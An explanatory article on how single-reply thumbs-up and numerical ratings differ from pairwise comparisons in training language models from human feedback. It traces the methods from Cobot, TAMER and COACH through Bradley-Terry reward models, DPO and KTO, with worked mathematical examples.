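# The return of binary and scalar ratings in training language models from human feedback

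## Judging one reply or comparing two

Chatbot developers train their language models partly on people's judgments of the models' replies. A person can rate one reply as good or bad, or pick the better of two replies to the same question. From 2017 to 2023, developers mostly used comparisons. Since then, judgments of single replies have come back, both in new training methods and through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. The two kinds of judgment contain different information, and a training method that works with one may not work with the other.

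### How a language model learns to answer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. In pretraining, developers fit it to an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

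The classic method for that further training comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, and is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors as annotators (people who judge outputs under written guidelines) and trained the model in three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in this case, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. The model learns to predict the next word, as in pretraining, but from a much smaller and more carefully prepared set of texts.

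Next comes the reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a numerical score. Annotators ranked several of the language model's outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. To build a reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and add a last layer that outputs one number. The annotators never supplied a number, though, only an order, so the developers need a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

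$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two replies to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$. The left side is the probability that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If $y_1$ scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73, and if it scores three points higher, 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, that means making $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ small.

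The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and shifts towards whatever earns reward. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all. The language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call the rule by which an agent chooses its actions its policy. For a language model the policy, $\pi_\theta$, is its set of probabilities over replies, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training can change. The goal is to find the policy that maximizes

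$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice the algorithm subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score of each reply. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reply that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.23 points.

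The penalty is used because the reward model learned from a limited range of replies. Its scores are unreliable far outside that range, so without the penalty the policy can learn to produce text that scores high but reads badly. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

The recipe worked well enough to become the field's template. Annotators preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Current models go through more than these three stages, but training on human preferences is still one of them.

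### Skipping the reward model

Reinforcement learning of this sort is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to reach the same goal without it. Their method, DPO, rests on a known result: the policy that maximizes the objective above has an exact form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

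The best policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model with every reply's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible reply. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

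The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and in the subtraction it disappears. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the language model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

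$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the data, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$. The first fraction is how much more likely the preferred reply has become since training began, and the second is the same for the rejected reply. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If the preferred reply doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the largest corrections, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

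DPO removes the separate reward model, but it still requires two judged replies to each prompt.

### What each judgment shows

Absolute feedback is a judgment of one output on its own. It can be a binary rating, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a scalar rating, which has more than two values, such as a score from 1 to 5. Comparative feedback is a judgment of which of two or more outputs is better. Annotators often record this judgment on a numerical scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which is still comparative feedback. Automatic correctness checks, such as a program that tests whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, also reward each output on its own, but they are not human ratings.

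Suppose prompt A has two replies whose true values are 2 and 1, and prompt B has two whose true values are 9 and 8. Under Bradley-Terry, the better reply to each prompt wins with probability $\sigma(2-1) = \sigma(9-8) = 0.73$. Comparisons within each prompt therefore can't distinguish the two cases, however many are collected. From this data, a model that fails on A and does very well on B looks the same as one that is middling on both.

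If a rater labels each reply good or bad, with 5 as the threshold, both replies to A are bad and both replies to B are good. The labels show the difference between the prompts but not the order of the replies within each prompt. For example, they don't show that the 9 is better than the 8.

The case also runs the other way. A harsh rater who takes five points off everything gives the scores in the fourth column below.

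| Reply | Worth | Label, threshold 5 | Harsh rater's score | Harsh rater's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 2 | bad | −3 | bad |
| A, second | 1 | bad | −4 | bad |
| B, first | 9 | good | 4 | bad |
| B, second | 8 | good | 3 | bad |

All four labels are now "bad", so they no longer show any difference between the prompts. The scores have all changed, although the replies have not. If the same harsh person had compared the replies instead, the gaps would still be one point and the probabilities still 0.73, because a rater's severity cancels when one person judges both replies. With absolute feedback, a developer has to estimate the severity and subtract it, which is feasible for an annotator who has scored a thousand replies but nearly hopeless for a user who has pressed a button twice.

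A rating on a ten-point scale would in principle record both how good each reply is and which is better, if raters used the scale the same way and could see small differences without a second reply for comparison. The second condition is hard to meet. *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, a 2025 study of language models as judges, identifies difficulty in telling subtle differences apart as the weakness of absolute scores. It also lists faults in comparisons. Unimportant differences of tone or style seem larger when replies are side by side, and judgments can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce a circle, because each reply has only one score. These findings concern machine judges, and human judges may differ in degree. The format does seem to affect judgment, since *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that scores for two replies side by side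 disagreed with scores for each alone in 58% of 500 comparisons.

### Does the missing level matter?

Rafailov and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot reveal a shift in reward that applies to every reply to a prompt, and that such a shift does not change the best policy under the standard training objective. If we add the same amount to the reward of every reply to prompt A, $Z(x)$ in the formula for the best policy grows by the matching factor, so every probability stays the same. The model has to answer A with something, so it should favor the better reply whether or not that reply's score is good. The level of reward matters for other purposes, such as finding out which prompts the model handles badly or whether the winning reply was fit to send at all. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a pair is often just the less bad one.

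Comparisons don't record how much better one reply is than another, and training needs that information. Improving a model on one prompt can make it worse on another, so someone has to decide which change matters more. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, a difference worth 100 points. Model B has a nicer style on the other two, worth 0.2 points each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 points overall.

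A short impossibility proof shows that no algorithm using comparisons alone can guarantee every developer the right model. Suppose two developers agree on which reply to each prompt is better, but disagree on how much each prompt matters. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm must produce the same model for both, and it can be the wrong model for one of them.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people disagree is a poor measure of how much better one reply is than another. A defender of Bradley-Terry could use it that way, since a narrow win splits people 55 to 45 and a large one 95 to 5. Whitfill and Slocum respond that most datasets contain a single judgment per pair, so there is no frequency to observe. They add that frequency measures how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters. Nearly everyone will reject a reply with a glaring spelling mistake or one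 with dangerous medical advice, so both comparisons come out near 100% even though the medical advice matters far more.

To address this, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other, over more than 25,000 pairs. In a small test, the candidate models differed on only three prompts, so people could say outright which model they wanted. A version of DPO trained on the annotators' amounts favored the right model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. This is decent evidence that the size of a gap is worth collecting, but it doesn't support rating replies singly, because the annotators were still comparing two replies. Whitfill and Slocum are rather dismissive of ordinary rating scales, arguing that a reply rated five out of five is not meaningfully five times as good as a reply rated one.

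Even so, a crude binary rating would catch the dangerous answer in their medical example, giving it a thumbs-down and every other reply, stylish or plain, a thumbs-up. This works only when the threshold happens to fall between the harmless flaws and the serious ones.

### Why chatbots collect single ratings

Annotators get two replies because their job is to compare them, but a chatbot user just wants an answer. Showing a second reply takes extra computation and gives the user more to read, so products do it only now and then. ChatGPT, for example, has sometimes shown two replies side by side and asked the user to choose. Lambert describes a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a specific response as one of the most common ways to collect feedback from models in use. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for training on single replies labelled desirable or undesirable, and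 argues that such labels are more abundant than preference pairs, and cheaper and faster to collect.

The result is unpaired data, meaning that nobody judged a second reply to the same prompt. Later users rarely send that prompt again, so a second rated reply is unlikely to come from them. A developer also can't make pairs by matching a thumbs-up on a recipe with a thumbs-down on a tax question, because the DPO loss requires $Z(x)$ to be the same for both replies, and $Z(x)$ differs between prompts.

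Accurate ratings of single replies can also push a model towards worse replies. Suppose the four replies in the table above are the only ones the model can write, and the chatbot shows the reply worth 2 for prompt A and the reply worth 8 for prompt B. Users fairly give the first a thumbs-down and the second a thumbs-up. A method that simply makes disliked replies rarer and liked replies more common will then push the model towards the reply worth 1 on prompt A and away from the reply worth 9 on prompt B. To avoid this, a method for unpaired data needs to estimate how good an answer to that particular prompt would ordinarily be, as a substitute for the reply nobody saw.

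## 2001 to 2019: people train agents with reward buttons

Programs learned from judgments of single actions before chatbots began collecting ratings. From about 2000, researchers ran experiments in which a person watched a program act in a small world, such as a game or a chat room, and rewarded or punished it along the way. Each button press gave absolute feedback on what the program had just done. These trainers knew they were teaching and could watch the program change.

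Such a program, or agent, starts in some state $s$ (the position of the pieces on a board, for example), takes an action $a$ and arrives in a new state, where it must act again. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer writes a rule that gives a reward $r$ at every step, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest total. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, so the total is

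$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts, while at 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for more than a third of its value.

The simplest way to let a person teach the agent is to replace the programmer's rule with a reward button. This works to some extent, but the rewards people give differ from those a programmer's rule produces.

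### Cobot and its users

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, an online community where people typed commands to talk, gesture and move between the rooms of an imaginary mansion. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) let LambdaMOO's users train it. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions. These included staying silent, reading out a sentence from the Boston Globe, introducing two users to each other, and starting a "roll call", a local word game in which people add their names to a statement they agree with. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. A hug counted as a weaker reward and a spanking as a weaker punishment, because users were already doing both.

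Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. The team expected a few people to do most of the training and didn't want them to decide how Cobot behaved for everyone.

In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards or punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 gave 20 or fewer, and 15 gave 50 or more. One person, "User M", gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. For most users the learned policy stayed close to random because there was too little feedback. For User M, Cobot learned to start a roll call 99% of the time. For "User S", who gave 69 rewards and punishments, it learned to comment on the social scene 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

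Cobot still got worse by the usual measure, average reward, which fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. Users' tastes changed, so a joke they enjoyed in May could be tiresome by September, and satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot's behavior around them had moved towards what they had rewarded.

The evidence is limited because it comes from only two users and from five months in a chat room that can't be repeated. Some of the feedback was also misdirected, since Cobot kept its older question-answering functions and people sometimes rewarded it for those. Regardless of these limitations, if satisfied people stop giving feedback, a developer can't tell from a falling average reward whether the agent has become worse or has learned its job.

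### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) ran a laboratory study in which 18 participants played a video game and trained a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another, in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Participants could communicate with Sophie only by dragging the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, which they could do at any time. Clicking on an object while doing so marked the reward as being about that object. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run discounted reward of each action, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.75.

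All but one of the participants taught her the task. While teaching her, they did several things the algorithm was not designed to handle.

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already leaned positive in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still mostly making mistakes, so her improvement alone doesn't explain the skew. Thomaz and colleagues offer two other explanations, which the experiment can't separate. People may have felt that a learner needs encouragement, and some said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on punishment because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it.

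Participants also rewarded actions that Sophie had not yet taken. Fifteen of the 18 sent rewards about the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of her. There was nothing yet to reward, so such a reward only makes sense as a hint to pick the object up next. The algorithm ignored which object the participant had clicked and credited the reward to Sophie's last action, which might have been putting down the spoon. For eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards were about the object Sophie had last used.

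The design may have encouraged this. The instructions called the messages feedback, but they also said that clicking on an object showed Sophie what the participant was talking about. People who are forbidden to give orders will probably try to use that. Many participants stopped giving object rewards once they noticed that these made no difference.

### TAMER: predicting the trainer

Cobot and Sophie both used the human signal as a reward to be added up over time. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that human feedback is different in kind from a programmer's reward. A programmer's reward may arrive only at the end of a game, so the agent has to work out which of a thousand earlier moves deserved it. A person who understands the game can judge a single move within a second or so, and that judgment already takes the move's likely consequences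 into account.

Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), treats the press as a label. The agent learns a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. In their experiments this was a linear model, $\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$, where $f$ is a list of numbers describing the state and the action and $w$ is a list of weights. At each time step the agent does the following:

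1. It checks whether the trainer has pressed a button since the last step. If not, the model stays as it is.
2. If there was a press of value $h$, it compares $h$ with the model's prediction and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference.
3. It computes $\hat H$ for every action now available and takes the one with the highest prediction.

Step 3 does not add up future rewards, so $\gamma$ in the formula above is zero. The model is the same kind as a chatbot's reward model, except that it learns from scores for single actions and the agent consults it directly at every move.

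Step 2 is simple in Tetris, where Knox and Stone counted placing a whole piece as one action and a piece took more than a second to fall. It is harder in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can press a button, so the car may be doing something else by the time the press comes.

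Knox and Stone therefore spread each press over the recent past. They start with a probability distribution for how long people take to react. The credit $c_t$ of a time step is the probability that the press was aimed at it, which is the area under that distribution between the step's beginning and its end. For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely, and no other delay possible. Suppose that the car pushed right twice, then left twice, and the trainer pressed "reward" just as the last step ended:

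| Before the press | Action | Part inside the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | left | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | left | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | right | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | right | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

A method that credited the latest action would reward pushing left. Here pushing right gets 0.75 of the credit. The update uses the credit-weighted average of the features, $\bar f = \sum_t c_t f_t$:

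$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot \bar f)\,\bar f$$

In a simplified example, the model has one weight for "right" and one for "left", both starting at zero, and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.2. The trainer's press is worth 1 and the model predicted 0, so the error is 1. The weight for right rises by 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the weight for left by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the same thing happens again, the prediction is 0.125, the error is 0.875, and the weights rise to about 0.28 and 0.09. The trainer probably didn't intend to praise left, but the weight for right is much higher, and over many presses at different moments the mistakes should mostly cancel out.

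Knox and Stone found that an agent could always take the action with the highest predicted reward without getting stuck in its first habit. The trainer punishes a bad habit until its predicted reward drops below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This only works if the trainer knows which actions are good.

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents, using two keys on a keyboard. At least a quarter of the trainers in each group could not program. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers without a computing background to expect about ten minutes of practice and 15 of real training. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that Knox and Stone ran themselves cleared about 30 per game after hundreds of games. In Mountain Car, the human-trained agents did better on average than one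 tuned conventional agent across all 20 attempts, and better than another for the first five.

Agents trained by people learned faster, but other Tetris programs eventually became more skilled, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought their agent had peaked. Results also depended a good deal on the trainer. In Mountain Car, agents taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the better conventional agent. Still, the results are fairly impressive for a few minutes of work by people who knew nothing about the algorithm.

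### Agents that circle instead of finishing

The decision to ignore the future had another justification, which became clear later. Suppose an agent is one step from a goal, and the trainer gives 1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. Finishing earns 1, and the episode ends. Stepping back and then forward again earns $-0.5 + \gamma$ and leaves the agent where it was, free to do it again. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, going back and forth forever is worth

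$$\frac{-0.5 + 0.9}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 2.1$$

which is more than twice the value of finishing. An agent that maximizes discounted reward will never reach the goal, although the trainer praised every step towards it and punished every step away. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 the loop is worth nothing and the agent finishes. In this example the behavior changes at a $\gamma$ of about 0.82.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of positive circuits. It results from the same tendency to praise that Thomaz and colleagues saw. If the trainer had punished the backward step with −1, the agent would lose reward by looping at any $\gamma$ below 1. But people tend to be more generous, and a single loop with a positive total reward is enough to trap the agent. In experiments on tasks where reaching the goal ends the episode, Knox and Stone found that an agent learning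 from human reward has to discount the future heavily to perform well.

A short-sighted agent learns what to do in each situation but not what the task is for. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, avoided short-sightedness by changing the task. In an episodic task, the agent stops receiving rewards once it reaches the goal. They converted simple episodic tasks into continuing ones, which go on indefinitely, so the agent could finish without losing future rewards and had much less to gain from circling. In several user studies this reduced the problem and in some cases removed it. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, learned successfully from human reward while looking far ahead, and they describe it as the first to do so. Agents trained this way also showed a better grasp of the task as a whole.

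The repair was incomplete. VI-TAMER recalculates the value of every state in each sweep, which is possible only because its world is small. When Knox and Stone updated nearby states more often than distant ones, as a realistic agent would have to, the positivity of human reward caused problems in continuing tasks too.

An agent can look ahead and still learn the task. Sophie's $\gamma$ was 0.75, and 17 of 18 people taught her to bake. The discount at which circling begins depends on the task and on how unevenly the trainer praises and punishes, so no single value is safe in every case.

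### COACH: praise for doing better than usual

Each reward the trainer gave in the example was a sensible comment on the step before it, but together the rewards made it worthwhile for the agent to repeat the loop. A reward can be treated as reinforcement, which the learner tries to collect, or as communication about what the learner should do. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) take the second view in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They cite earlier research, including a 2015 paper led by Ho, in which agents that treated human feedback as reward often fell into such loops.

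They also ask what trainers are judging when they press a button. TAMER treats each press as a judgment of an action in a given state. If that is right, the same action in the same state should get the same press, regardless of how the agent has behaved recently. Knox and Stone already doubted this in 2009. They guessed that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but had not tested it.

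MacGlashan and colleagues asked an unstated number of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds, depending on the group, it walked straight through the green ("bad"), took a detour ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how the three groups rated the same first step.

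| First two rounds | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the detour when the dog had been trampling the green, and to punish it otherwise. The "bad" group's feedback differed from that of each other group by a statistically significant amount. Such feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that the same action is rated differently depending on how the agent has been behaving. If chatbot users rate this way, a thumbs-up means that a response was better than usual, not necessarily that it was good.

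There is a standard quantity in reinforcement learning that behaves like this, the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ now and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. $V^\pi(s)$ is the total to expect from following the policy all along. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior. Suppose that the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 6 and 10, and that the dog chooses once, at the start:

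| The dog's habit | Usual value | Advantage of bad | Advantage of alright | Advantage of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% bad, 10% alright | 0.6 | −0.6 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| 90% alright, 10% good | 6.4 | −6.4 | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| 90% good, 10% alright | 9.6 | −9.6 | −3.6 | 0.4 |

Trainers praise a bad dog for taking the alright route but punish a good dog for taking it. Animal trainers teach difficult tricks in a similar way, by rewarding rough attempts first. Trainers also give less praise for the good route as it becomes routine. A trainer who gives feedback like this will gradually stop pressing the reward buttons as the agent improves, as Users M and S did with Cobot.

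The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), is a simplification of an older design. An actor-critic agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. That estimate is, on average, the advantage, and the agent uses it to make the action more or less likely. If a person's feedback is already an advantage, the agent doesn't need the second part. COACH puts the press $f$ in its place:

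$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

The fraction is the direction to change the policy's weights $\theta$ to make the action more likely. A positive press moves the weights in that direction, and a negative press moves them the opposite way. COACH strengthens the action after any reward, even one smaller than expected, whereas TAMER would first compare the press with the reward it predicted.

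MacGlashan and colleagues tried both algorithms on a small wheeled robot that had a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, a co-author, could press a button for −1, +1 or +4. COACH applied each press to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. The weight halved roughly every half second for ±1 but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so one +4 could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

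The robot learned five behaviors with COACH, each in under two minutes. To teach one of them, driving to a cylinder, the trainer first trained the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave a +4 when it arrived. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviors but failed at the two that required combining lessons, and it tended to forget earlier lessons as it learned new ones.

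They also constructed a case to show why. The trainer gave many rapid rewards for staying still in front of the ball, which TAMER summed into a large number, and then trained the robot to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, got a single reward, and then drove off. If the model had predicted 10 for staying and 4 for moving, a reward of 1 would count as an error of −9, so the praise would make the robot less likely to stay still.

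This is a real flaw in TAMER, but the comparison wasn't neutral, because the only trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for. Knox and Stone, however, had reported that TAMER clearly didn't unlearn in Tetris, though their evidence also came from a session in which one of the researchers did the training.

The results of the dog experiment match the advantage less closely than the theory requires. When a dog that has taken the detour twice takes it again, it is doing exactly as well as usual, so the advantage is zero, but people gave it −18.3. They seem to have been comparing the dog's behavior with the route they wanted as well as with its past behavior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, describes feedback as a judgment of recent behavior relative to the policy the trainer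 wants, which is closer to what this group did. The researchers had also told participants beforehand that their dog was bad, alright or good, which may have set expectations that people in a real training session would form more slowly or not at all.

The word "convergent" in COACH's name also needs qualification. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the basic update settles on a policy that no small change can improve, if the trainer's feedback equals $Q^\pi$ or the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) find that COACH can behave sub-optimally under all three kinds of feedback they examine, including advantage feedback. They propose a variant, E-COACH, and prove that it converges for all three.

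### What it means when nobody presses

Cobot received no feedback after about 19 of every 20 actions, and a learning method needs a rule for that case. Knox and Stone leave the TAMER model unchanged, because the trainer may be looking away or may have left satisfied. COACH also makes no update when the trainer doesn't press a button. Both rules are cautious, but they discard information if the trainer's silence follows a pattern.

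Some trainers mostly praise and others mostly correct. Suppose that one trainer rewards 80% of correct actions and punishes only 10% of errors. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence makes it an error with probability

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

If a trainer instead punishes 80% of errors and rewards 10% of correct actions, silence is 82% likely to mean approval by the same calculation. SABL, an algorithm from a group led by Loftin that included several of the COACH researchers, uses similar reasoning. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, it treats each response as evidence about the behavior the trainer wants, and it can learn from the trainer's record how often that person gives explicit rewards and punishments.

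The weakness of SABL is that, like TAMER, it assumes feedback doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. If a trainer praises generously at first and then falls silent once the agent has learned, the rates from the early sessions would make the silence look like disapproval.

The studies also disagree about whether trainers give less feedback over time. After Cobot, Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to decline over a session with Sophie, but it rose. Participants gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the ratio climbed over the first three quarters of training until many participants were near or above one reward per action. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realized it was working.

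The two results may describe different stages of the same process. Sophie's teachers were playing for $5 to $10, depending on how well she baked, and ended the game when they judged that she was ready. They hardly reached the later stage, in which Cobot's users were satisfied and had little reason left to press. The Tetris trainers also stopped once they thought the agent could get no better. Isbell and colleagues had worried about the early stage, expecting users to lose interest quickly unless they could see that their training changed something, and the behavior of Sophie's teachers supports this. But MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the trainers may simply have been tired, which would also explain the decline.

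## 2017 to 2023: comparisons become standard while ratings of text are tested

COACH learns only while a person is watching. This is practical for a robot that can learn in two minutes, but a program learning an Atari game can need thousands of hours of play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of the agent's behavior and trained a reward model to evaluate the rest. People compared two pieces of behavior instead of scoring what the agent had just done.

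### Why Christiano and colleagues used comparisons

In these experiments, a contractor watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't tell. The reward model gave every moment of a clip a number. Training used the Bradley-Terry formula to adjust these numbers so that the clips people chose had higher totals. Meanwhile, the agent kept training to increase the reward the model currently predicted, and the contractors received new clips of its behavior.

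Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, agents on simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons they made themselves.

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the robots. This is plausible, since it's hard to say whether one second of half-learned walking deserves a 3 or a 4. But they give no figures for this observation and don't report an experiment in which people gave scores.

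The researchers also ran a related test with a computer program in place of the people. One reward model learned from the program's comparisons, and another from the exact total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. A model that learns from scores is typically trained to minimize squared error. A 10% error on a clip worth 500 gives a squared error of 2,500, while predicting 0 for a clip worth 5 gives only 25, so training mostly fits the large rewards. In the Atari games, the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, and neither method was consistently better. Ratings on a five-point scale don't vary nearly as much as the robotics rewards, so the robotics result is only weak evidence against rating text.

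The two clips in a pair usually began in different situations, so a choice between them could also show which situations were good to be in. Language-model developers later compared replies to the same prompt, which does not provide this information.

### Language-model developers adopt comparisons

Researchers applied the method to text within two years. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators the beginning of a passage and four ways to continue it, and asked them to pick the best one. A model trained on about 5,000 of these choices was roughly as good as one trained on 20,000.

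But comparisons didn't guarantee good data. In the same project, annotators preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original, but the researchers thought these summaries were fairly poor. To address this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. Annotators then agreed with researchers on 77% of the comparisons checked, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

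Stiennon and colleagues collected nearly 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They justify using comparisons instead of scores only in a footnote, which cites ACUTE-Eval, a 2019 method for evaluating chatbots by comparing conversations. They also cite a 2019 system by Böhm and colleagues, which had shown that ratings could work for summarization on a small scale. It learned its reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, and people preferred its summaries to those of a system trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap. Stiennon and colleagues also used seven-point ratings, but only to evaluate their finished models.

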